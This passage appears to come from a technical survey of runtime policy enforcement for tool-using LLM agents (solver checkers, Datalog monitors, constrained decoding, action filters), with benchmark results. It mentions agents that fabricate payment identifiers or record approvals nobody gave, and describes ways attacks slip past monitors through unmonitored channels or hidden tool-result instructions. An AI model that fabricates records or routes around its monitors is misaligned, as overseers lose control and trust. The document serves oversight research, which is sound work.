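In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) used the SMT solver Z3 to check an airline agent's tool calls before they ran. They first translated the airline's policy into formulas, with help from a language model. Before each call, GPT-4o extracts the relevant facts from the conversation and the call's arguments. The solver then determines whether these facts, the policy and the call can all be true together. If the solver finds that they can't, the checker blocks the call and gives the agent a minimal set of conflicting statements.

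The test used the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. Without the checker, about half of the agent's calls that changed data were invalid. The checker reduced that share to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct calls, and the share of tasks it completed rose only slightly.

An exact solver can let bad calls through if its facts are incomplete. Here, "sat" means only that the call *could* comply. Suppose the shop used the same method for N2 and GPT-4o failed to extract the original payment method. The solver could then fill in PayPal as that method, so it would approve a refund to PayPal. The shop should instead have the solver check whether the call could *break* N2, and refuse the call if the result is "sat", so that missing information leads to a refusal.

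Extracted facts can also be wrong. If the customer says "I paid with PayPal", a language model reading the conversation might record that claim as a fact. Querying the order database directly avoids this.

The policy formulas can have gaps too. One automatic translation of the airline policy permitted customers to cancel within 24 hours of booking but did not forbid cancelling later, so the solver allowed late cancellations. Winston and colleagues had to review and adjust the formulas by hand. For the plan verifier built by He and colleagues, formalising each benchmark's policy took a few hours, and the team still found wrong and missing rules when they audited the results.

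*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) translates policy documents into ordinary program code in advance and runs this code before each tool call. *VeriGuard* also formally checks the generated policy code before applying it to the agent's actions. In both systems, a language model can help write the rules without having to judge each call.

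Letting a language model judge the calls seems to work badly. Nguyen reports in *VerAct* that having models verify their own actions reduced performance by 41%, mostly because they confused the order of events or made arithmetic errors. Automata and solvers handle both kinds of problem reliably. In VerAct, the model chooses the action and a symbolic program checks that it is safe. Over 28,080 episodes with four models, VerAct completed 80.1% of tasks without violating a constraint, compared with a success rate of 15.4% for guardrails that a model wrote as code. The low success rate of generated guardrails is a reason to test such code on compliant cases before using it.

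### Datalog and the origin of information

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use Datalog, a language that derives new facts from recorded facts and rules. Their system is called FORGE, and an earlier version was called PCAS. In its notation, N1 could read:

```
Deny(a) :- ReadOrder(a, order), not VerifiedOwner(order).
```

A Datalog rule can refuse an action if it reads an order whose owner the agent has not verified. Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false, so if the record of a verification is missing, this rule refuses the call, which is the safe outcome. But a rule that refuses calls influenced by suspicious text wrongly lets a call through when the record of that influence is missing.

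Datalog suits rules about influence because its rules can refer to themselves. FORGE keeps a graph of messages, calls and results, with an edge from each event to the later events it may have affected. One rule marks text from outside sources as untrusted, and another passes the mark along the edges. If an agent reads a supplier's document, summarises it and tries to email the summary, the mark reaches the email through the summary. A third rule can then block the email if it goes to an outsider and also depends on confidential data. An automaton that reads only tool names could not tell this email from a harmless one.

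In τ²-bench's retail tasks, FORGE's rules track each order's original payment method, as N2 requires. Across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, FORGE raised average task success from 86.3% to 87.4% in the retail tasks and from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline tasks. In the airline tasks, GPT-5.2's success rate rose the most, from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. The check usually took less than a millisecond, and the average time per task rose by less than 7%.

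A stricter policy interfered more with ordinary tasks. In a test with malicious instructions hidden in tool results, FORGE reduced the share of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks also fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. Some of this loss came from the policy's strictness. In the same system, a different policy that blocked important actions whenever untrusted text was present left the success rate on ordinary tasks at only 33.2%.

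An SMT solver searches for values of unknown quantities, so it suits rules with unknown amounts or dates. A standard Datalog engine does no such search and is better suited to rules about approvals, ownership and influence. The shop needs neither for its four refund norms (N1 to N4), because three small automata and a database lookup are enough.

### Predicting a breach

These checkers intervene only when the next call would break a rule. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025) is designed to intervene earlier. Its monitor describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It uses past runs to estimate how often each situation leads to each of the others. These estimates form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next situation depends only on the current one. The monitor uses the chain to calculate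 the probability that the run will stay safe, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

For N3, suppose that after a refund the agent's next call is a notification 90% of the time, a harmless lookup 6% of the time, and `close_case` without a notification 4% of the time. After a lookup, it faces the same choice again. The probability p that it eventually sends the notification satisfies

```
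p = 0.90 + 0.06 · p,    so    p = 0.90 / 0.94 ≈ 0.96
```

With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor does nothing. When the notification service is slow, past runs might show that only 50% of next calls notify the customer, while 40% are lookups and 10% are closures. In that case, p falls to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.10), or about 0.83, and the monitor intervenes.

Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun tested this on a household agent using GPT-4o mini. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

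| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the probability of staying safe is below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if it is below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn if it is below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping at 0.9 prevented most unsafe runs but also nearly all useful work. The warning preserved most of the work, but the model could ignore it, and one run in seven was still unsafe. For a norm that must never be broken, such as N1, the shop would still need a check that blocks the call.

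In the driving tests, earlier warnings also came with more false alarms. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. At 0.7, one warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run, so its warnings did not distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones.

The estimates came from only 30 runs per task or scenario. Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun calculate that formally guaranteeing the accuracy of the household models would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The guarantee would cover only the facts in the model, so a chain that does not record whether the notification service is working can't predict the effect of an outage. With stored results, the household check took less than 50 milliseconds, which is slower than a simple rule but short compared with a language model's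 response time.

### When every action breaks a norm

A checker that can only allow or refuse calls has no good option when everything the agent could do violates a norm. For example, if a customer opts out of messages just after a refund, the agent breaks one norm by sending the refund notification and another by closing the case without it.

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2021) designed a supervisor that checks an agent's possible moves before each turn. The agent is a program that learned to play the arcade game Pac-Man by trial and error, not a language model, and it is subject to a "vegan" norm against eating ghosts. The supervisor works out which moves comply using defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions in which some rules can override others. The agent then chooses among the compliant moves.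 If there are none, the supervisor selects the least bad move.

Pac-Man has only a few possible moves, so the supervisor can compare them all. A language-model agent could write countless calls, and a runtime checker receives only the one the agent proposes. To use this method, the shop would need a short list of fallback actions, such as sending the notification anyway or handing the case to an employee. It would also have to decide which norm matters more, because the logic only applies a ranking it is given.

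### Gates in products and coding agents

Cloud companies have begun to promote similar checks. *The economics of AI verification* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon Web Services uses automated reasoning to turn business policies into formal logic and control agents' actions. Palumbo and colleagues group Cedar, an Amazon policy language, with systems that decide mainly from a user's identity, group memberships and the attributes of a resource, and that keep little or no record of earlier events. With such a gate, the shop could enforce N2 by supplying the original payment method with each request. For N1, another program would have to record whether verification succeeded and supply that as well.

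Oracle's *From AI Assistance to Governed AI Action* proposes a policy component that evaluates each important action before it reaches a tool and denies some actions by default. It describes a conceptual architecture rather than a finished product.

Coding agents can use the same kind of gate. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a developer can register a program, called a hook, that runs before a tool call and can block it. Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to control `git push`, the command that uploads code, in Microsoft's VS Code Copilot Chat. The agent may upload only after security scans have covered every recent edit. This rule resembles N1, except that the permission can lapse. A new edit moves the automaton from "scanned" back to "not scanned", and the agent has to run the scans again.

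### Routes around the check and dead ends

A runtime check works only if every relevant action passes through it. Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on this and on the recorded facts being accurate. FORGE does not cover agent code that opens a raw network connection instead of using the monitored libraries. In the test with hidden instructions, the few attacks that still had an effect worked through the agent's final text reply, which FORGE did not check. The refund agent could also reveal order details in a chat message, even if the checker controls all six of its tools.

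*PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that some required steps in the telecom tasks of τ²-bench use tools that only the customer can operate. A gate on the agent's tools can't block those steps or make the customer carry them out.

The checker also has no record of what the agent intends to do next. Suppose the payment system accepts only one refund per order, and the shop owes a customer 60 euros for a jacket and 5 euros for late delivery. If the agent refunds the 5 euros first, the checker finds no violation and allows the call, but the agent can no longer refund the jacket. A check of the whole plan could have caught the mistake if its model of the tools included the one-refund limit. Dantas and colleagues regard runtime monitoring as the most mature way to enforce norms on agents, but note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

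The same limitation can lead to a dead end. The checker allows a refund while the notification service is down, because N3's automaton does not track the service. Yang and colleagues' monitor tests whether an accepting state remains reachable, but even it would allow this refund unless its formulas included the service's status.

The shop can prevent the most obvious dead ends by adding lookups. For example, the checker can query the notification service before allowing a refund, and hold the refund if the service is unavailable. Such lookups cover only causes that someone has foreseen, and the service can still fail between the refund and the notification. To rule out dead ends more generally, the checker needs a model of how the tools can behave, so that it can calculate in advance which actions always leave a compliant way to continue.

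## Constrained decoding and action filters compared on the same tasks

A mask and a runtime check can enforce the same norm, so compliance alone isn't enough to decide which one a developer should use. Agent-C and SafeDec both constrain a model one action at a time, and their developers tested them against filters, which let the model choose freely and then refuse or replace bad actions. Agent-C, which Kamath and colleagues built, controls customer-service agents much like the refund agent. SafeDec controls robots that navigate buildings.

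### Agent-C's rules

Agent-C has a small rule language with five predicates. `Before` and `After` require one call to come before or after another, `Seq` requires two calls to occur in a given order, and `Forall` and `Exists` set conditions on a call's arguments. Suppose `verify_identity` returns the customer's number, or an error if verification fails. N1 and N3 could then look like this:

```
N1   Before( read_order(order = o), True,
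             f: verify_identity(),  output(f) == state(owner(o)) )

N3   After( issue_refund(order = o), True,
            notify_customer(order = p),  o == p )
     ∧ ¬Seq( close_case(), True, notify_customer(), True )
```

Under the first rule, the agent may read an order only after a verification call has returned the number of the customer who owns it. `output` refers to the result of an earlier call, and `state` refers to a lookup in the shop's database. The tool developers supply these lookups, which only read data.

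N3 needs two parts because `After` alone would accept a notification sent once the case has closed. The second part forbids notifications after `close_case`, so the agent has to send the required one before closing the case.

A rule in the language can't depend on the result of a call that hasn't run yet. The language also has no operator for the next step, so the shop could not require the notification to be the call immediately after the refund.

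A language model can write these rules. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the retail policy, the list of tools and lookups, and one worked example. An 8-billion-parameter agent scored the same under the generated rules as under the handwritten ones, although the generated rules contained redundant checks. Claude did better than o1 did at writing rules for AgentSpec, but Claude's prompt also explained in detail how to write a rule.

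### Does any compliant continuation exist?

When the model has written a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and all the rules into one logical formula. The solver Z3 then determines whether the formula can be true:

```
Is there a continuation β such that
    trace so far + proposed call + β
satisfies every rule and comes to an end?
```

The test has to check whether at least one continuation complies, since requiring every continuation to comply would rule out all refunds. The solver returns "sat" for a refund because a notification can follow. It returns "unsat" for `close_case` straight after a refund because N3 then both requires and forbids a notification.

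This checks that the norms, taken together, have not been permanently violated. Agent-C can therefore detect a conflict between two norms that separate automata would miss. It also mostly avoids the problem Winston and colleagues had with missing facts. Agent-C takes past events from the trace and other facts from the database, so the solver has little left to choose except what happens next.

That freedom lets the solver assume that `notify_customer` will work even while the notification service is down, so Agent-C can still lead the agent into a dead end.

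Z3 has two minutes for each check. Agent-C accepts a call only if the result is "sat", so it rejects any call whose check times out. This is the safe outcome, but it can block a compliant call.

The single formula also prevents the agent from reporting a breach. Suppose the shop learns that a verification was invalid and corrects the trace. No continuation can now satisfy N1, so the solver returns "unsat" for every call, including the `report_breach` call that N4 requires. The shop would have to remove N1 from the formula before the agent could report anything.

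### Generation with backtracking

With an open-weight model, Agent-C controls generation as follows:

1. The model writes a tool name. If it writes ordinary text instead, Agent-C checks whether the run may end there.
2. The model writes the arguments one at a time, while a grammar keeps the call well formed. If a value has the wrong type, the generator deletes that argument and the model writes another.
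3. When the call is complete, Agent-C looks up the facts that the rules need and runs the solver.
4. If the result is "sat", the call goes to the tool. Otherwise the generator returns to the point just before the tool name, and the model writes a new call.
5. After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C records an error message, which becomes part of the model's next prompt.

The grammar restricts which tokens the model can generate, but Agent-C checks the norms only at step 3, and they never block a token. In the PayPal case, the model can write the whole forbidden refund before Agent-C discards it. Kamath and colleagues describe Agent-C as detecting violations during token generation, which is true in the sense that the check happens before the call leaves the generator.

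Discarding the whole call has an advantage over masking because it lets the model choose a different tool. A mask that blocks PayPal at the payment method pushes the model into refunding the card. If the call is discarded, the model starts again from the tool name and can write to the customer instead. If the model samples at random and has enough attempts, starting again removes the distortion that a mask causes within a single call.

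The distortion over a whole run remains, because Agent-C allows a call whenever a compliant continuation exists, however improbable. *Stateful CARS* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) studied workflows small enough to list every possible run, and found that checking one action at a time could put the distribution over runs 0.97 away from the correct one, where 1 would mean no overlap. The paper's sampler is exact, but the computation it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the run, and a pilot test found no gain in usefulness for an agent.

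According to *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), a constraint that lists only tool names is most likely to remove the answer that names no tool. A refund agent under such a constraint would have to call a tool even when the customer had only asked about opening hours. Agent-C lets the model reply in text.

### Results on customer-service tasks

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the customers. The agents were three open-weight Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and each test ran three times.

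They compared Agent-C with an unguarded agent and two filters. One filter was AgentSpec, with the same policies rewritten as rules that reject any call that violates them. The other was DynaGuard, a language model that judges calls against the written policy. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it to read a policy and a dialogue, decide whether the dialogue complies, and explain any violation. All three guards sent the agent an error message when they stopped a call.

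Each cell in the table has two percentages. The first is conformance, the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policy. The second is utility, or the safe success rate, the share of tasks in which it followed the policy and also completed the task.

| Tasks and model | Agent-C | AgentSpec | DynaGuard | No guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, 32B | 100 / 53.31 | 84.06 / 37.39 | 77.10 / 9.57 | 37.69 / 25.52 |
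| Retail, 14B | 100 / 52.77 | 85.17 / 31.98 | 79.77 / 8.41 | 31.41 / 17.45 |
| Retail, 8B | 100 / 42.11 | 85.75 / 29.36 | 69.20 / 7.19 | 23.48 / 11.30 |
| Airline, 32B | 100 / 35.83 | 79.33 / 38.67 | 69.39 / 17.01 | 35.33 / 17.33 |
| Airline, 14B | 100 / 35.17 | 73.33 / 34.00 | 74.70 / 23.97 | 30.67 / 14.67 |
| Airline, 8B | 100 / 39.27 | 65.33 / 26.67 | 65.78 / 16.79 | 34.67 / 12.00 |

Agent-C had the highest utility in five of the six rows. The exception was the airline tasks with the 32B model, where AgentSpec completed 38.67% of tasks without a violation and Agent-C completed 35.83%, a difference of between one and two of the 50 tasks. Some of those tasks are also faulty. Princeton's *Benchmark* page describes a cleaned airline set that leaves out, for example, tasks with past dates that make the requested action impossible. Under Agent-C, the smallest model did better than the largest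 on the airline tasks, which is another sign that these scores can't support fine distinctions.

Even if AgentSpec's lead there is real, the system let the agent break the policy in about a fifth of the airline runs. Agent-C's failures were all tasks that the agent left unfinished or got wrong without breaking a rule. An airline would probably find a few extra unfinished cases easier to fix than unauthorised cancellations.

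A filter would not necessarily miss the violations that occurred under AgentSpec. In one, the agent correctly verified the caller and then tried to read someone else's order. An AgentSpec rule could look up the order's owner and refuse the call. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and the gap in conformance partly reflects how much those rules covered.

DynaGuard did worse in the retail tasks than no guard at all. In one task, a customer wanted to exchange two tea kettles. DynaGuard failed to stop the agent from reading the order before checking who the customer was, then rejected many other calls, so the agent never finished. Hoover and colleagues had trained DynaGuard mainly on conversations between a user and a chatbot, with a median of two turns. A record of tool calls is a different kind of text, so this result is weak evidence about language-model judges in general.

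Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail and 17 airline tasks in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids, such as a refund to a payment method other than the original. Agent-C prevented the harmful outcome every time. Depending on the model and domain, the customer succeeded in 6% to 23% of cases without a guard, 0% to 20% with DynaGuard and 0% to 14% with AgentSpec. Because one task changes a rate by about six percentage points, the exact rates matter less than Agent-C's lack of failures.

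### Closed models

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 run on their providers' servers, where Agent-C cannot control the tokens, so it uses reprompting instead. The solver checks each complete call, and if the call fails, Agent-C discards it and sends the whole prompt again. Both models followed the policy in every run with Agent-C, and their utility rose slightly.

| Model | Guard | Retail: conformance / utility | Airline: conformance / utility |
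|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.04 / 76.52 | 70.00 / 42.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100 / 80.46 | 100 / 43.54 |
| GPT-5 | None | 91.88 / 71.01 | 71.33 / 38.00 |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100 / 73.62 | 100 / 42.84 |

These figures are higher than the better-known ones in the abstract, which puts conformance without a guard at 77.4% for Claude and 83.7% for GPT-5. The abstract's conformance figures match an average over all the tasks, including those with malicious customers. Its utility figures changed between versions. In the later version, for the ICLR conference, Kamath and colleagues report that utility rose from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5, which matches the tables when the retail and airline tasks are combined.

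The malicious customers account for much of the difference. In the 17 retail tasks with these customers, Claude without a guard followed the policy in only four and broke it to do what the customer wanted in five. A model that rarely breaks a rule with honest customers can still need a check. But reprompting is a filter with retries, so the results for closed models support the solver's check rather than constrained decoding.

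### Backtracking against reprompting

Kamath and colleagues also ran the 8B model with both versions of Agent-C. The rules and the solver stayed the same, and both versions reached 100% conformance, so this test comes closest to isolating the effect of moving the check into generation. Putting it beside the earlier results shows how much each change added to utility:

| 8B model | Retail utility | Airline utility |
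|---|---|---|
| No guard | 11.30% | 12.00% |
| AgentSpec | 29.36% | 26.67% |
| Agent-C with reprompting | 36.52% | 36.73% |
| Agent-C with backtracking | 42.11% | 39.27% |

Both AgentSpec and the reprompting version check finished calls. The reprompting version scored 7 points higher than AgentSpec on the retail tasks and 10 points higher on the airline tasks, because it has fuller rules and allows repeated attempts. Backtracking added another 5.6 points in retail (about six tasks) and 2.5 points in airline (about one task).

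The savings in tokens are clearer. Backtracking reduced the output per model request from 600 to 359 tokens on the retail tasks and from 899 to 415 on the airline tasks, a cut of up to 54%. It also reduced input tokens by up to 40%, because the model did not have to process the whole prompt again after a rejection.

Backtracking reduced output almost entirely because Agent-C discarded less text. In retail, it discarded 257 tokens per request with reprompting and 18 with backtracking. The remaining output was about 340 tokens per request with either method.

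Part of the backtracking version's advantage comes from its grammar, which prevents malformed calls as the model writes them. The reprompting version has to reject those calls afterwards. The discarded tokens include both malformed and forbidden calls, so the experiment does not show how much backtracking would help a shop whose model already wrote well-formed calls.

Agent-C is still slow, even though its retries take less computation. With the 32B model, an average task took 480 seconds under Agent-C, 409 under AgentSpec and 333 without a guard. DynaGuard took 494 seconds and needed about 12 gigabytes more graphics memory than Agent-C, because it runs a second language model. With the 8B model, Agent-C more than doubled the time for a retail task, from 149 to 331 seconds. Not all of the added time is spent on checking, since an agent that gets further with a task may also make more calls.

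### Runs that end with a duty unmet

Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C passes to a tool leaves at least one compliant way to continue, and that every run ending in a state they call the safe end satisfies all the rules.

The first result is enough for N1 and N2. Once a call breaches either one, no continuation can comply, so Agent-C never passes on such a call, however the run ends.

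N3 depends on the second result, which has a gap. An agent might issue a refund and then write "Your money is on its way" without calling `notify_customer`. The solver determines that the trace is not allowed to end there, so Agent-C ends the run in an error state instead of the safe end. The theorem does not cover this run, and the refund has gone out without the notification. However, the shop's program can detect the error state and send the notification itself.

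The formal model also treats any reply without a tool call as the end of the session. In a real chat, the agent might ask after the refund which email address to use. The shop would have to run the final check when the case ends rather than at every message, or the question would cause an error.

The perfect conformance in the tests is little evidence about norms like N3. Nearly all the rules in the retail policy concern what must happen before an action. The agent must identify the customer before it helps, get confirmation before it changes an order, and check the order's status before it cancels. A checker can enforce such rules by refusing calls.

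The trace isn't enough to verify compliance with one of these rules, which requires the customer's explicit "yes" before any change to the database. To make the rule checkable, Kamath and colleagues added a tool named `action_confirmed`, which the agent calls to record the customer's approval. The solver checks that the agent called the tool, but not that the customer agreed. An agent that records an approval nobody gave would satisfy the formula and still break the policy. A shop could prevent this by having its own program record the confirmation, for instance when the customer presses a button.

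### SafeDec: masking a robot's next move

Robot navigation allows a simpler comparison because each token is a complete action. *SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) uses three transformer models, SPOC, Flare and PoliFormer, that receive camera images and an instruction such as "find a mug". At each step, the model assigns probabilities to a short list of moves, such as going forward or turning. Masking a token therefore also masks an action, so Agent-C's two layers are a single layer here.

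The rules concern the robot's position, which a move does not state directly. SafeDec therefore uses a simple model of motion to predict where each move would take the robot. It writes its rules in signal temporal logic, which resembles LTLf but can also describe continuous quantities such as distance. Three of them are:

- Avoidance: the robot must stay out of certain regions.
- Ordering: the robot must not enter region 2 until it has reached region 1. This has the same form as N1.
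- No return: once the robot leaves a certain region, it must not enter it again.

All three are safety properties. Kapoor and colleagues left out rules that require something to happen eventually, so SafeDec has no counterpart to N3.

SafeDec has two versions. Hard masking gives a move zero probability if the predicted position would break the rule. Soft reweighting only makes such a move less likely. It uses a score r, called robustness, which is positive if the rule holds and negative if the robot would break it. For avoidance, r can be the distance to the edge of the forbidden region, counted as negative inside it. The method then raises the move's logit z, the number from which the model computes the probability:

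```
new z = z + β · exp(α · r)
```

Suppose two moves start out equally likely, and one would leave the robot half a metre inside the region and the other half a metre outside. With α = 1 and β = 1, the safe move becomes about 2.8 times as likely as the unsafe one, and raising β to 10 makes it more than 30,000 times as likely. The unsafe move always keeps some probability, which Kapoor and colleagues defend by arguing that the prediction may be slightly wrong.

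The filter in the comparison acts after the model picks a move. If the move is predicted to cause a violation, the filter replaces it with a default action, such as turning on the spot. Engineers have long used this design, known as the Simplex architecture, for safety-critical machines.

### Hard masking against the filter

Kapoor and colleagues ran each combination of model, rule and method for 200 episodes in simulated homes. The agent obeyed the rule in every episode with hard masking and with the filter, so the table gives only task success for those two methods. For the other two, the first number is the share of episodes in which the agent obeyed the rule, and the second is task success. All numbers are percentages.

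| Rule and model | Filter | Hard masking | Soft reweighting | No guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance, SPOC | 72.0 | 72.5 | 93.0 / 76.0 | 72.0 / 82.5 |
| Avoidance, Flare | 78.5 | 81.0 | 83.0 / 82.5 | 75.5 / 82.0 |
| Avoidance, PoliFormer | 75.5 | 78.5 | 87.5 / 83.5 | 77.0 / 82.5 |
| Ordering, SPOC | 69.0 | 70.5 | 91.0 / 75.0 | 76.0 / 80.0 |
| Ordering, Flare | 70.0 | 73.0 | 89.0 / 79.5 | 72.0 / 80.5 |
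| Ordering, PoliFormer | 67.5 | 72.5 | 95.0 / 78.0 | 71.0 / 81.5 |
| No return, SPOC | 68.5 | 71.0 | 96.0 / 77.5 | 84.0 / 79.5 |
| No return, Flare | 74.0 | 76.5 | 96.0 / 80.0 | 82.0 / 81.0 |
| No return, PoliFormer | 66.5 | 69.5 | 94.0 / 74.0 | 82.0 / 79.0 |

Hard masking had a higher success rate than the filter in all nine rows, by 0.5 to 5 points. With 200 episodes and success rates near 72%, the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so chance could explain any one of these differences, even the largest.

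The consistency of hard masking's lead is more persuasive. Hard masking also led by 1 to 5 points under a fourth rule, which confined the robot to permitted regions. Its average lead over all twelve combinations is 2.8 points, roughly twice the standard error if the episodes were independent, so a small real advantage seems likely.

The unguarded models succeeded in about 80% of episodes, more than with either strict method, but that figure includes episodes in which the robot broke the rule. Without a guard, SPOC obeyed the avoidance rule in only 72% of episodes, so its safe success rate was at most 72%, compared with 72.5% with hard masking. The same comparison favours hard masking in five of the nine rows, and in the other four the published figures are not enough to tell.

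Soft reweighting usually completed more tasks than hard masking, but the robot still broke the rule in 4% to 17% of episodes. In a summary for the ICML 2026 conference, *SafeDec* recommends soft reweighting as the better balance between safety and finishing the task. That may suit a robot that should keep off a carpet, but not N1, where each violation exposes a customer's data.

Kapoor and colleagues also combined SafeDec with a policy already trained to avoid fragile and dangerous objects. Hard masking reduced its safety cost, a measure of how badly the robot violated these limits, from 0.205 to 0.015, while task success fell from 86.5% to 82.0%. With Flare, a policy without this training, hard masking reduced the safety cost only from 0.192 to 0.115. Training and masking can therefore complement each other, but masking does not always bring an independent measure of harm close to zero.

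### When the prediction is wrong

Hard masking is only as reliable as the motion model behind it. To test this, Kapoor and colleagues added random errors of about a centimetre (5% of a normal step forward) and one degree (3.3% of a normal turn) to the robot's movements at each step. With all three robot-control models, the robot obeyed the rules only slightly less often, under both hard masking and soft reweighting.

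This is encouraging for small, random errors. A motion model that has a consistent bias, or that omits a person walking through the room, could do more damage. Predictions for a refund agent can also have larger errors. A robot that misjudges a step ends up a centimetre off, but a failed identity check leaves the agent in a different legal position from a successful one. Agent-C handles this by waiting for the actual result before it checks the next call.

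### The gain at equal compliance

In both experiments, the versions with equal compliance differed by at most about six points in task success. The difference comes mostly from what replaces a bad action. Kapoor and colleagues argue that a filter's default may be a move the model would hardly ever have chosen, and that it can disrupt a model whose next move depends on its earlier ones. A mask selects from the remaining moves that are likely under the model. For the refund agent, the default would typically be to hand the case to an employee, which is safe but wasteful if the agent could have offered a gift card.

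A filter can get the same benefit as constrained decoding by having the model choose again. When each action is a single token, masking the forbidden actions gives exactly the same probabilities as sampling from the model until it picks a permitted one. SafeDec's filter never resamples, so its results show the drawbacks of substituting a fixed default action rather than those of checking after the model has chosen. Agent-C's reprompting version does ask the model again, and its main drawback is the extra text the model has to process and write.

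A shop that runs its own model can expect backtracking to waste fewer tokens and perhaps complete a few more cases. A shop with a hosted model can get the same compliance by reprompting, but uses more tokens for each rejected call. The size of either benefit depends on how often the model proposes something forbidden. Without a guard, the 8B model followed the retail policy in 23% of ordinary tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 93%, so the checker has far fewer calls to reject with a stronger model. All the language models in these tests have been superseded, and with honest customers the advantage of backtracking is probably smaller now than the 8B results suggest.

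## What agents do after an action is refused

When a checker refuses an agent's call to send a refund to PayPal, it ensures only that the call does not run. The customer still has no refund, and the agent chooses what to do next. It might offer a gift card, send the same call again, give up, or make up a payment identifier that looks valid.

Two experiments from 2026 measured what agents do after a refusal, and their results seem to conflict. Elkoussy and Perez found that most models followed a procedure better when a checker refused bad calls and gave a warning. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found that a verifier stopped up to 94% of non-compliant proposals, yet the agents almost never completed a task without a violation.

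### Warnings and forced stops

In Elkoussy and Perez's benchmark, an agent has to follow a set procedure. For example, it fetches a list, sends the even numbers to one tool and the odd numbers to another, and combines the results. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names like `tool_a`, so a model can't rely on what it already knows. Correct runs take 2 to 50 calls.

The formulas that the system checks before each call, plus those it can decide only at the end, give every finished run a compliance score:

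```
C = 1 − (weight of violated constraints) / (weight of all constraints)
```

Constraints on the order and number of calls carry about 73% of the weight. A score of 0.9 means that the constraints a run satisfied carry 90% of the weight on average, not that 90% of runs were free of violations.

Elkoussy and Perez ran seven models 360 times in each of three settings. With no enforcement, the system only scores the finished run. Block-and-warn refuses a violating call and returns a warning, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it with the same arguments. Soft-block also refuses violating calls and ends the run after three violations of the same constraint.

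| Model | No enforcement | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn raised the scores of five models, most of all DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had the lowest score without it. It slightly lowered the scores of the two models that complied best without enforcement.

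Block-and-warn is not strict enforcement, because a refused call goes through if the agent repeats it. The models rarely repeated a refused call, so most of the gain must come from agents that did something else after the refusal. Still, a shop could not use block-and-warn for N1.

According to the paper's text, soft-block is the worst setting for four models, but its table shows this for only three: Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6. The average score was 0.747 with soft-block, 0.764 with no enforcement and 0.855 with block-and-warn. An agent can score low under soft-block without making more forbidden calls, because a run that ends early also violates every constraint that required a later call.

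Following the procedure did not reliably lead to the right answer. Without enforcement, Qwen3-Next had a compliance score of 0.874 but answered correctly in only 43% of runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.735 and answered correctly in 94%. Block-and-warn raised the share of correct answers by only about two percentage points on average.

### Training on the compliance score

An agent that proposes fewer forbidden calls has fewer refusals to recover from. Elkoussy and Perez therefore also used the compliance score to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The score made up half of the reward, and correct answers and similarity to a reference trace made up the other half.

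On the full benchmark, the model's compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775 and its share of correct answers from 13% to 57%. It also needed only 9 calls per run instead of 50. On procedures left out of training, compliance rose from 0.628 to 0.803, so the model had not just memorised the training tasks. Because the reward had three parts, the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the compliance score. The trained model still broke some constraints, so it would need a checker for any norm it must never break.

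### The Verifier Tax

Sah and colleagues used the same airline and retail tasks from τ-bench as the Agent-C tests. They tested two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and the 9-billion-parameter GLM-4-9B, in three versions of the agent:

- The plain version runs every call that the model proposes.
- The second version splits the work between a planner, an actor that writes the call, and a verifier that approves or rejects it.
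- The third version also gives the verifier explicit safety rules.

Three runs of each combination made 2,970 episodes. The verifier was the same language model that had planned and written the call. When the verifier rejected a call, the actor received its criticism and tried again. After a third rejection in the same turn, the system let the action through.

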